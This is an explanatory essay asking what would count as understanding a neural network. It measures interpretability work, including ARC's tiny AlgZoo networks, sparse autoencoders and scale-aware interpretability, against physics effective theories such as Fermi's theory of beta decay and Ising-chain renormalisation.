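# What would count as understanding a neural network, judged by the standards of effective theories

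## The question, and what a reader needs to know about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function performs some task well. Neural networks translate text, write software and predict the shapes of proteins without a programmer specifying how. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, but its researchers disagree about what would count as success. One candidate standard comes from physics, where researchers often understand a system through an effective theory, a description that leaves out fine detail and includes an estimate of the resulting error.

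A full copy of a network's weights predicts the network's behaviour perfectly, because running the copy gives the same output as running the original. Yet having the copy does not by itself give anyone a better understanding of the network, and any standard for understanding has to account for this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the problem precise in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For any network and any input x, one can write down every arithmetic step by which the network gets from x to its output y. They call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network maps x to y. Although the trace contains no mistakes, they do not call it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

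A smaller description cannot be more accurate than the copy, so it has to do something the copy does not. It can cover many inputs at once, whereas the copy needs a separate run for each, and it can show which parts of the network matter for a given behaviour.

### Weights, activations, layers and training

A network with ten weights is enough to show the difference. It comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published in January 2026. Its task is to take in two numbers, one after the other, and give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC's researchers built one version by hand, with every weight set to +1 or −1.

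The network has two neurons, P and Q. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or passes on zero if the total is negative. With a and b as the two inputs, the computation runs as follows:

1. After the first number, P = max(0, a) and Q = max(0, −a). At least one of them is zero, and P − Q always equals a.
2. After the second number, P takes the new value max(0, b − P + Q), which is max(0, b − a). Q takes the new value max(0, P − Q − b), which is max(0, a − b).
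3. The score for the first position is P − Q, or b − a. The score for the second position is Q − P, or a − b. The higher score gives the answer.

If the inputs are 3 and 5, the neurons go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −2, and the network picks the first position, where the 3 was.

Two of the ten weights bring the inputs to the neurons, four carry the values of P and Q from one step to the next, and four turn those values into scores. The values of P and Q are called activations, and they change with every input, while the weights stay the same. A layer is a group of neurons that compute their activations at the same stage. ARC's network has one layer and applies it once for each number, whereas a large language model sends its activations through dozens of layers in sequence, each with its own weights.

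All this arithmetic amounts to subtracting one number from the other and reading the answer off the sign. This is a reduced description of the network, meaning an account that is smaller than the full list of its weights. It covers every pair of unequal numbers, whereas the trace for 3 and 5 covers only one, and it explains why the network never gets such a pair wrong.

Researchers seldom set weights by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four components of a system that learns its weights: an architecture (the arrangement of neurons and layers), a dataset, a task and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on the data. The usual learning rule starts from random weights and repeats one update many times:

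θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales how far each update moves the weights in the opposite direction.

ARC also trained a ten-weight network on the two-number task. Its weights are less tidy, and it errs on roughly one pair in 13,000, but the researchers could still explain it. For the pairs where mistakes occur, the network multiplies the two inputs by slightly different numbers before subtracting one from the other. The multipliers differ by about one part in two thousand, which accounts for the error rate. Subtraction is still a good description of the network's answers, with a known error.

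### Why full access is not enough

Everything in these examples was open to inspection, and so are the largest models, at least to the people who train them. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. In many other complex systems, scientists have to infer the governing equations from observations. Simon and colleagues identify complexity as the obstacle, because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways, and no one has yet found a simple way to characterise the data.

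Their remark concerns training, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi make much the same point about the trained network. An interpretability researcher can measure any internal value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any part at will. They compare this researcher to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom as she likes. Knowledge at that level does not by itself provide an understanding of the whole.

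Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that current systems contain "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Even much smaller networks are hard to understand. In January 2026 the largest AlgZoo network that ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 weights. They had tried hard to understand one with 432 weights and failed. For the ten-weight network, they could divide the possible inputs into regions where the network acts as a simple linear function, then check each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, the number of successive steps in the computation, so writing out such a check for a deeper network takes far more information than writing out its weights.

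ARC's standard is high. It requires an estimate of the network's accuracy derived from the weights alone, using no more computation than testing the network on random samples. Under a more lenient standard, ARC's partial findings about the 432-weight network would earn some credit, and they illustrate most of the field's vocabulary.

### Features, circuits, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A 2022 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the internals of networks, compares neural networks with ordinary computer programs, in which most bytes of memory represent a single thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons, by contrast, respond to several kinds of input at once, which makes the neuron a poor unit of description.

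Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a weighted sum of neuron values. ARC's 432-weight network is trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, which it reads in sequence. One of its features is the largest number so far (or zero, if no number has yet been positive). Two of its sixteen neurons together represent this feature. One stores the maximum before the latest number arrived, and the other stores the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeded that maximum. Their sum is the current maximum, which neither neuron gives alone. On the sequence 4, 1, 6, the pair takes approximately the values (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 2), with sums of 4, 4 and 6.

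A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that is said to carry out one computation. The same two neurons and the weights that link them form a circuit. At each step, the first neuron adds up the pair's old values, and the second subtracts that total from the new number and keeps the result if it is positive. ARC's researchers found the circuit by reading the weights, which show that other neurons have almost no influence on the pair. This description matches the neurons' behavior only approximately, and the researchers did not yet have a way to handle the error, which grows as the analysis moves on to more complicated neurons.

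Reading the weights in this way is rarely practical in a large model, and guessing the features in advance is risky. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small network that did clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, a method researchers recognised only in retrospect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without anyone having to name them beforehand. It is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features it finds depend on the size of the dictionary. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary is larger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add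 that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal value, made to see what follows. Suppose a researcher stops ARC's network partway through a run of small numbers and sets the pair of neurons to (10, 0). If the account of the circuit is right, the pair should behave as if a 10 had appeared, and its sum should stay at 10 until a larger number comes along. Interventions matter because activations can correlate with a property that the rest of the network ignores. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require two things besides correlation before they say that a pattern of activations represents a property. Deleting the information must hurt the network's performance, and adding it when the input lacks the property must make the network more likely to treat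 the input as having it.

### Three families of criteria

People judge accounts of a neural network by different criteria. Under a compression criterion, a good account is short compared with the behaviour it reproduces. Under a mechanism criterion, a good account's steps match those inside the network. Under a prediction criterion, a good account lets someone forecast what the network will do on untried inputs.

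The full copy of the weights does perfectly on mechanism and prediction and fails only on compression. But compression isn't enough for understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is smaller than the original file, and in general nobody understands the contents better for having zipped them. Vaintrob (2025), in *Dmitry’s Koan*, describes a different failure. In a language model with 80 billion weights, simple statistics about which words follow which, over runs of three or four words, account for almost all of the fall in loss since before training. These statistics fit on a personal computer, but they reveal next to nothing about how the model works, and used as a language model they do worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's small first model of 2018. A high score on prediction can therefore mean little if the measure gives most of its credit for easy predictions.

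Published definitions of understanding tend to combine the families. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This combines mechanism with prediction and sets no limit on length. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, combines prediction with compression. It defines understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress its data. On that definition, the copy falls short for the additional reason that it is stored on a disk and is not a mental model. Two researchers who use different definitions could agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether either of them understands it.

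### Where the physics proposal came from

The suggestion that physics could supply a better standard took shape in a series of online posts in January 2025. Vaintrob opened the series on 2 January with *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*, a commitment to write through the month. He was then working with Lauren Greenspan and Lucas Teixeira at PIBBSS, a research organisation, on a team that reviewed basic research in AI alignment and interpretability. *Dmitry’s Koan*, an early entry, contains an early version of the proposal, which is that people only ever interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The scale runs from the word statistics to an account that explains every bit of noise left over from training. Vaintrob regards both ends as silly, so a researcher has to choose a point between them and defend the choice.

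Physicists make such choices routinely, and in *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan (14 January 2025) argued that their habits might carry over to AI. She valued their intuition for when they can ignore a detail. But she thought that theorists overrate simplicity, and that their tricks may work in physics only because the rest of physics is already there to support them.

Later that month, in *Renormalization Redux* (2025), Greenspan and Vaintrob named a particular technique, renormalisation. Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with fewer summary variables. Renormalisation does this step by step, adjusting the remaining quantities so that large-scale predictions stay correct. The post's subtitle refers to quantum field theory, but the technique does not involve quantum effects here. When a reader asked about this, the reply in the comments was that Greenspan and Vaintrob had in mind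 statistical field theory, which uses similar mathematics for systems with many interacting parts. They acknowledged that the idea still needed much development. Most earlier work of this kind dealt with networks of nearly infinite width, and in the simplest version of that limit a network cannot learn new features. They called their own list of research questions "wildly speculative".

On 5 February 2026, Greenspan and colleagues, now a group of twelve that included several physicists, published a fuller statement, an agenda for what they call scale-aware interpretability. They want tools that track how features combine at different resolutions and that bound the influence of whatever the description discards. They claim that renormalisation suggests useful questions to ask about an interpretability method and ways the method might fail, but not that modern networks are renormalisable in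 the field theorist's strict sense. They hope for guarantees about when fine detail is safe to ignore, "or at least diagnostics". A diagnostic would be useful but much weaker than a guarantee, because it can warn that a description may be inaccurate without limiting how wrong the description can be.

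## What physicists require of an effective theory

The classic example of an effective theory is Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, which physicists have used since the early 1930s. Another example, a simplified model of a magnet called the Ising chain, takes only a few lines of algebra to renormalise.

### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In beta decay, a neutron inside an atomic nucleus turns into a proton and gives off an electron and a neutrino. Fermi treated this as an interaction of all four particles at a single point and used one constant for its strength, now called the Fermi constant, G_F.

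The Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, adds an intermediate step in which another particle, the W boson, carries energy and momentum from one pair of particles to the other. Physicists give masses and energies in the same unit, the GeV. A proton has a mass of about 0.94 GeV. The Particle Data Group's *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (2024) reports an average measured mass of 80.37 GeV for the W.

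A Standard Model calculation of the decay contains the factor 1/(M² − q²), where M is the mass of the W and q measures the energy and momentum that it carries. When q is smaller than M, this factor equals a series:

1/(M² − q²) = (1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …)

*Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) shows that keeping only the first term, 1/M², recovers Fermi's theory. This term does not depend on q, and an interaction with the same strength for every q acts at a single point. The W no longer appears in the theory as a particle. Its mass M and the strength g with which it interacts with other particles affect only the value of the Fermi constant, through G_F/√2 = g²/(8M²).

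The series also gives the error. The first term divided by the full factor is 1 − q²/M², so Fermi's theory underestimates the factor by exactly the fraction q²/M². In a decay that releases an energy E, q is at most about E, so the error is at most about (E/M)². Including the second term reduces this limit to about (E/M)⁴.

| Energy E | Error with one term | Error with two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.106 GeV (mass of the muon) | 1.7 in a million | 3 in a trillion |
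| 1.78 GeV (mass of the tau) | 0.05% | 2 in ten million |
| 10 GeV | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% |
| 80 GeV | about 100% | about 100% |

The muon and the tau are heavier relatives of the electron, and both decay through the weak interaction, the force behind beta decay. *Leptonic μ- and τ-decays* gives the same error ratios for these decays. In ordinary beta decay, the energies are around a thousandth of a GeV, and the error is less than one part in a billion.

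Experiments have tested the theory at both ends of this table. At the low end, *Detailed Report of the MuLan Measurement of the Positive Muon Lifetime* (Tishchenko, Battu and colleagues, 2012) reports a measurement of the muon's lifetime to one part in a million, based on about 1.6 trillion positrons detected from decaying muons. *Contributions of the W-boson propagator to muon and tau leptonic decay rates* (Ferroglia and Sirlin, 2013) calculates that the terms Fermi's theory omits also change the muon's decay rate by about one part in a million. (The rate depends on the square of the factor above, which doubles the error, but q is usually well below the muon's mass, which reduces it.) Physicists therefore took almost eighty years to measure the lifetime precisely enough for the omission to matter.

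At high energies, Fermi's theory predicts that the chance of a weak interaction in a collision rises in proportion to the energy of the beam. *Electroweak and beyond the Standard Model results from HERA* (Zhang, 2008) reviews results from HERA, a collider in Hamburg that fired electrons at protons. Data from one of its experiments in 1993 showed that the chance rises more slowly. In these collisions, the W reduces the rate by a factor of (1 + Q²/M²)², where Q is the momentum transferred and M is the mass of the W. At Q = M the rate is a quarter of Fermi's value, so the theory breaks down where the series predicts it will. Physicists could therefore estimate the mass of the W from how the shortfall varied with Q. An early fit gave 76 GeV, with a statistical uncertainty of 16 GeV and a systematic one of 13 GeV, and a later fit gave 82.9 GeV, with an experimental uncertainty of 1.8 GeV.

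Physicists care less about the size of an error than about whether they can reduce it. Fermi's theory has an error of 25% at 40 GeV, but adding the next term reduces the error to 6%, and adding another reduces it to 1.5%. Manohar mentions that the non-relativistic quark model, which physicists use for protons and similar particles, also has an error of about 25%, but it has no next term because it is not the start of a series. He therefore counts it as modelling and not as an effective theory, even where its predictions are good.

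### The Ising chain

The one-dimensional Ising model is a row of spins, each either +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, and a single number, the coupling K, measures how strong this tendency is relative to the disordering effect of heat. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e raised to the power K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …). At K = 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time.

Suppose a physicist cares only about long distances and wants a description with half as many spins. She can remove every other spin by adding up the probabilities for both of its possible values, a procedure that physicists call decimation. The derivation is standard, and both *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course, and Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, go through it:

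1. The spin s₂ sits between s₁ and s₃ and contributes a factor of e^(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)). Adding the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree.
2. A direct link between s₁ and s₃ with a new coupling K′ would contribute A e^(K′) if they agree and A e^(−K′) if they disagree, where A is a constant that does not affect the probabilities. The link reproduces the sums in step 1 if A e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A e^(−K′) = 2.
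3. Dividing one equation by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K.
4. Since tanh K′ = (e^(2K′) − 1)/(e^(2K′) + 1), it follows that tanh K′ = (cosh 2K − 1)/(cosh 2K + 1), which simplifies to **tanh K′ = (tanh K)²**.

The average product of two neighbouring spins is tanh K. At K = 1 it is 0.76, which is the 88% of pairs that agree minus the 12% that disagree. Spins two places apart have an average product of 0.76², or 0.58. Removing the spin between them makes them neighbours, so the new coupling K′ must satisfy tanh K′ = 0.58, which gives K′ = 0.66.

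Adding up the cases is coarse-graining, and changing the coupling from K to K′ makes the procedure renormalisation because the change keeps the predictions for the remaining spins correct. A physicist who deleted every other spin but left the coupling at 1 would predict a correlation of 0.76 between neighbouring remaining spins, when the true value is 0.58.

The remaining spins are twice as far apart as before. *Introduction to renormalization* describes the next step, rescaling, which shrinks all lengths by half so that the new chain looks like the old one with a different coupling. The physicist can then reapply the same formula. Starting from K = 1, the coupling becomes 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. This sequence, which physicists call a flow, ends at a fixed point, a value that further steps leave unchanged. The only fixed points here are zero and infinity, and every finite coupling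 flows to zero. So at any temperature above absolute zero, spins far enough apart are practically independent.

So far the description is exact for the spins that remain. It becomes an approximation if the physicist drops the coupling and treats the spins as independent. She then takes the average product of two spins to be zero, when it is (tanh K)^r for spins r places apart in the original chain. At K = 1, this is 0.34 for spins four places apart and 0.013 for spins sixteen places apart. If she can tolerate an error of 0.02 in this average, she can treat spins fifteen or more places apart as independent.

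The flow also shows which variables matter. MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, adds a magnetic field h that pushes every spin towards +1. Near absolute zero, where neighbours almost always align, h doubles at every step because each remaining spin also takes on the push that acted on a removed neighbour. A field too weak to notice in one spin can therefore decide the state of a long stretch of the chain. A variable whose influence grows with each step is called relevant. Near the fixed point at K = 0, the coupling K is irrelevant because each step makes it smaller. But near absolute zero, small departures from perfect order grow by a factor of about 1.4 per step, so temperature is relevant there. Relevance therefore depends on where the system is in the flow. Greenspan and colleagues concede that the distinction is sharpest near a fixed point and only a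 heuristic elsewhere.

Some details vanish completely when spins are removed. Singh and Singh also consider a chain whose couplings alternate between two values, K₁ and K₂. Removing every other spin leaves a chain with a single coupling, given by tanh K′ = tanh K₁ × tanh K₂. If the two couplings are 1 and 0.5, the new coupling is 0.37. An ordinary chain with a coupling of 0.68 also ends up at 0.37 after one step. The two chains then have the same description, and no measurement on the remaining spins could distinguish them. This is a small, exact case of universality, which means that systems with different fine detail obey the same large-scale description. Physicists rely on universality much more widely. In the MIT notes, the two spin values can also stand for two kinds of atom in a mixture, or for full and empty cells in a gas.

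The chain is an unusually easy case, however. On a square grid, each removed spin has four neighbours, and the sum over its two values gives three different results, depending on whether the neighbours split four to none, three to one or two to two. A single new coupling cannot reproduce all three, so the coarser grid needs extra interactions between diagonal neighbours and among groups of four spins, as lecture notes from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, also indicate. Further steps generate more, and physicists have to discard some to keep the list manageable. MIT's notes describe most such approximations as "uncontrolled", meaning nobody has a bound on the error.

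### Derived and fitted theories

The physicist in the Ising example derived her new coupling from the old one. Fermi could not do this, because nobody knew of the W boson in 1933. He started from the range of electron energies that experimenters had observed, Wolfgang Pauli's recent suggestion that neutrinos exist, and the existing theory of electromagnetism, according to the philosophy paper *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding* (Weingarten, 2026). Physicists call a theory built this way bottom-up, and one derived from a finer theory top-down. They can now also derive Fermi's theory top-down, from the Standard Model.

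A fitted theory makes predictions only if there are more measurements than adjustable constants. Fermi's theory easily meets this condition. As Manohar explains, the muon's lifetime fixes G_F, and the theory then predicts the energies and polarisation of the electrons from muon decay without further adjustment. The theory leaves out the W, and fitting G_F to the lifetime absorbs only part of the resulting error. The rest remains because, as *Leptonic μ- and τ-decays* shows, the W does not change every feature of the decay in the same proportion.

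Fitting gives a poorer estimate of where the theory stops working. G_F has the units of one over an energy squared, so 1/√G_F, which is about 300 GeV, is a natural guess for the limit. The true limit is the mass of the W, about 80 GeV. The guess is too high because G_F depends on both g and M, and a measurement of G_F alone cannot separate them. This matters when someone uses the theory near its limit. At 40 GeV, someone who trusted the guess would expect an error of about 2%, when the actual error is 25%. Manohar points out that the guess is still good enough to show that the omitted terms are tiny in muon decay.

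Deriving a theory's constants from a more detailed theory also has a drawback, because mistakes about the fine detail can carry over into the coarse description. Manohar gives the example of an engineer designing a bridge. In principle, the density of steel depends on the mass of the top quark, an elementary particle. If one fixes the strength of the strong force at very high energies and calculates down to lower ones, the proton's mass varies as the top quark's mass to the power 2/27, so doubling the top quark's mass would make protons about 5% heavier. An engineer who derived the density of steel this way would need to know about top quarks. Measuring constants at the scale where they will be used, in this case by weighing a piece of steel, removes that need.

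Sometimes physicists know the finer theory and still cannot derive the coarser one by hand. In 1966 they calculated how particles called pions scatter off each other, before they had the theory of quarks that explains what pions are. They now have that theory, but deriving the constants of the pion theory from it is so difficult that they usually still fit them to experiments. Interpretability researchers, who have a network's complete weights, are in a similar position.

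### The checklist

Both examples meet six requirements, which can serve as a standard for other theories.

| Requirement | Fermi's theory | The Ising chain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated scale | Energies well below 80 GeV | Distances of at least 2ⁿ places after n steps |
| Few variables | Four particles and one constant, G_F | One coupling, K′ |
| Closure | G_F is enough to calculate a decay, without the W | K′ is enough to calculate the next coupling, without the removed spins |
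| Error estimate | About (E/M)² | None for the remaining spins, or (tanh K)^r for treating them as independent |
| Known limit of validity | Fails as E approaches M | Gives no answers about the removed spins |
| Reach across systems | All weak processes at low energy | Uniform and alternating chains, magnets, mixtures and gases |

Closure means that the summary variables predict their own future as well as the full detail would. It usually concerns change over time, but in the chain, steps towards coarser scales take the place of time. On the square grid, closure fails if the physicist keeps only one coupling.

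An effective theory must use few variables, but more than one set of variables can be correct. Manohar cites the physicist Sidney Coleman, who showed that two theories in one dimension of space are identical even though they are written in terms of entirely different kinds of particle. The composite objects of each theory are the basic particles of the other.

An error estimate applies only to a particular observable. When calculating the energy levels of hydrogen, physicists can ignore the weak interaction unless they need an accuracy of about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts. But they can't ignore it when calculating the small differences between how atoms and their mirror images behave. The weak interaction is the main cause of those differences, because the electromagnetic and strong forces are unchanged by mirror reflection. Manohar concludes that there is no universal rule for deciding in advance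 what to leave out.

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cutoff, or limit of validity. One marks the point beyond which finer detail stops contributing, and the other marks the point beyond which physicists need a new theory. The spacing between the remaining spins is a cutoff of the first kind, since the old description still holds at shorter distances but is unnecessary at longer ones. Fermi's theory has a cutoff of the second kind at the mass of the W, above which it is wrong. Physicists now regard the Standard Model as an effective theory too, although they have not found the energy at which it fails.

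*Bottoms Up* (2022) recounts how, after 1933, Fermi's theory grew from a formula for one kind of nuclear decay into the standard description of every weak process at low energy. Physicists kept the framework even after discovering that the weak interaction distinguishes left from right, because they could add this distinction to the four-particle interaction.

### Understanding or only calculation

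A theory could meet all six requirements and still be only an efficient way to calculate. Weingarten describes the common view that effective theories are temporary tools, useful until physicists find the complete theory that explains why they work. If that view is right, an effective theory of a neural network would be convenient but would not amount to understanding the network.

According to Weingarten, the philosopher Henk de Regt proposes that someone understands a phenomenon if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to people who can recognise its qualitative consequences without doing the exact calculation.

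The Ising chain meets this criterion. Anyone who knows that squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller can see from tanh K′ = (tanh K)² that the chain must be disordered over long distances, whatever the starting coupling. Adding up all of the roughly 10³⁰ arrangements of 100 spins would confirm the disorder for one value of K, but it wouldn't show why the disorder occurs for all of them. The colour of the sky is another example. Manohar's argument takes a few lines and uses almost nothing about what atoms contain. Visible light has too long a wavelength to resolve the parts of an atom, so atoms must scatter it in proportion to the fourth power of its frequency. Blue light has nearly twice the frequency of red, so the air scatters it up to 16 times as strongly.

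De Regt's criterion of intelligibility depends partly on who is using the theory. A particle physicist can see consequences in Fermi's theory that a chemist cannot. The six requirements on the checklist concern only the theory and the system it describes, so an account of a network might meet all six and still give its readers no understanding, if all they can do with it is run it.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice study minimal models, which resemble the real system so little that their success seems to need an explanation. In Weingarten's summary, they hold that a minimal model explains a system's behaviour if both belong to the same universality class, meaning that they share a large-scale description. Showing this also shows that the details on which they differ are irrelevant. For example, a uniform Ising chain can explain the long-distance behaviour of an alternating one because decimation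 proves that the alternation disappears. On this view, someone who had only noticed that the uniform chain fits the data would not have an explanation, however easily they could use the model. They would still meet De Regt's criterion, which does not require knowing why a simple theory succeeds. Batterman and Rice's account is therefore harder to satisfy for a neural network, because it would require a proof that the small model and the large one share their large-scale behaviour.

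Weingarten, writing in January 2026, argues that an effective theory can explain a phenomenon better than a more fundamental one does. Her main example is Fermi's theory of beta decay. A physicist who places the theory's cutoff just below the mass of the W builds in the fact that particles above the cutoff make a negligible difference to beta decay at the accuracy required. A physicist who uses the full Standard Model has to work this fact out. The cutoff also makes the theory simple enough for a physicist to see its consequences, as de Regt's criterion requires. Weingarten concludes that understanding does not depend on how fundamental a theory is.

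Her case is strong for questions about how decays behave at low energies, but weaker for the question of why the weak interaction is so weak. In Fermi's theory, the small value of G_F is a measured input. In the Standard Model, it follows largely from the large mass M of the W, since G_F is proportional to 1/M². Weingarten accepts that the two theories can provide different, complementary pieces of understanding, and this is easier to defend than a general ranking in either direction.

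Many philosophers would object that idealisations are false. Fermi's theory leaves out a particle that exists and treats an interaction as if it happened at a single point, which it does not. If understanding something means grasping truths about it, a theory that contains falsehoods seems unable to provide understanding, however well it predicts.

One way to answer is to drop the demand that a theory be true. De Regt requires only that the theory fit the evidence and be consistent, and he accepts that a false theory can provide genuine understanding. Weingarten's example of what this allows is the ether theory, which explained light as a wave in a medium that does not exist. Catherine Elgin also drops the demand, but she ties idealisations more closely to the facts. She calls a good idealisation "true enough" because it draws attention to a feature it shares with the real system.

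Other philosophers still demand truth, but of a model's conclusions. Insa Lawler argues that falsehoods can help us understand something without being part of what we understand. The ideal gas law relies on false assumptions about molecules, but people can use it to learn true things about real gases, including how they depart from the law. Angela Potochnik holds that idealisations help people see causal patterns that a more accurate description would obscure. Rice doubts that one can separate the true parts of a model from the false ones. He judges the model as a whole, by whether it preserves the large-scale pattern of what would change if conditions were different.

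Weingarten herself replies that an idealisation has two kinds of content. "There are no W bosons" is false as a description of nature, but it is true as a statement about scale, meaning that at these energies the W makes a negligible difference beyond its contribution to G_F. She thinks the true statement contributes directly to understanding, whereas Lawler would treat the idealisation only as a means of reaching that statement.

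This reply works for Fermi's theory because physicists can support the word "negligible" with a number. They could not do this precisely in 1933, and for decades the best estimate of the theory's limit was too high by a factor of almost four. The true content Weingarten finds in the cutoff therefore depends on the error estimate. Someone who leaves out part of a neural network without knowing how much it contributes has made the false statement and cannot yet replace it with the true one. Even with an estimate, "negligible" has no meaning until they say which measurement they mean and how accurate it must be.

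## Deciding what the description must predict, and how precisely

We can't tell whether a detail of a network is negligible until we decide what to predict. For example, ARC's trained ten-weight network can be described briefly as subtraction, but this description leaves out a mismatch δ of about one part in two thousand. On the pairs it gets wrong, the network compares b with (1 + δ)a instead of a.

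The short description is good enough for someone who wants to predict the network's answers on random pairs and will accept one wrong prediction in 1,000, but not for someone who will accept only one in 100,000, because δ changes the answer for about one pair in 13,000. The choice of inputs also matters. If the two numbers always have the same sign and differ by less than one part in two thousand, the network gets roughly half the pairs wrong, and the short description predicts none of these mistakes. Someone who wants to predict the two scores, and not only which is higher, also needs to know the overall size of the network's multipliers, which has no effect on the answer.

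We can't answer "Do we understand this network?" until we specify an observable, a set of inputs and the largest error we will accept. In Greenspan and colleagues' account, a feature can be relevant to one class of behaviours and not to another, or at one scale and not at a coarser one.

### What goes in and what must come out

Greenspan and colleagues turn this idea into a specification for any method of coarse-graining a network. The method takes a set of features, a notion of scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables with an error budget. It must return a smaller set of features, a ranking of them by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything it dropped.

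The ten-weight network is small enough that we can fill in every entry. Where it makes mistakes, the gap between its two scores is proportional to (b − a) − δa, so the candidate features are the difference b − a and the correction δa.

| | Entry | Ten-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| In | Features | b − a and δa |
| In | Scale and cutoff | The gap between the numbers relative to their size, down to one part in 2,000 |
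| In | Observable and error budget | The position the network picks for random pairs, with at most one wrong prediction in 1,000 |
| Out | Smaller set of features | b − a |
| Out | Order of relevance | b − a, then δa |
| Out | Bound on the rest | δa can change the answer only if the numbers are within one part in 2,000 of each other, and does so for about one pair in 13,000 |

Each entry is harder to fill in for a large model. Suppose a company wants an account of when its language model refuses dangerous requests. The features might come from a sparse autoencoder, with the size of the dictionary as the scale. The observable might be the share of dangerous requests it refuses, with an error budget of one percentage point. The company would still have to choose the requests, because a feature that responds to fictional settings might hardly matter when people ask directly, yet determine whether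 the model refuses when an attacker hides the request in a story. The last entry in the table, a bound on what the dropped features can do, is the hardest to supply. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous bounds in toy models and under restricted conditions, and hope to build on those.

They also warn that researchers can't choose the scale entirely freely. A network trained on limited data learns structure only down to a certain resolution. A researcher can describe the network more coarsely than that, but a tool with a finer cutoff would produce features that correspond to nothing the network has learned. A researcher who kept coarse-graining without using an observable to decide when to stop would end up with noise, much as the coupling in the Ising chain flows to zero.

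### Training in general, or one trained network

The choice of observable also determines which system the description is about. Some descriptions are about the training process, and predict how low the loss will go with twice the data or how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable. Others are about the computation inside one trained network, and explain why it gave a particular answer or predict what it would have done if a certain activation had been different. A theory can be excellent for training and of no use for explaining a trained network's computation, and much of the physics-inspired work concerns training.

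Simon and colleagues give the fullest case for a theory of training. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object. They argue from five bodies of work that such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Without the nonlinear step in each neuron, a network is just a product of matrices, and for certain starting weights and data one can calculate its whole course of training. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.
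2. Networks become simpler as their width approaches infinity. The outcome depends on how fast the theorist shrinks the weights as the width grows. Dividing the final layer's weights by the square root of the width gives a "lazy" network, whose internal features stay as they were at the start. Dividing by the width itself gives a "rich" one, whose features change.
3. Some overall measurements obey simple laws. One of these is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the most steeply curved direction. If each update uses the whole dataset, the sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there.
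4. Researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training. Under one scheme for scaling weights and learning rates, the best learning rate barely changes with width, so engineers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures, for example, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

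The law for sharpness shows what an explanation in learning mechanics looks like. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with sharpness (curvature) λ, each update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up closer to it. With λ = 250, the factor is −1.5, and every overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary is at λ = 200, which is 2/η. Real losses differ from a perfect bowl in ways that push the weights back towards flatter regions, so training hovers at the boundary instead of diverging. No one has yet explained why sharpness rises to the boundary in realistic networks.

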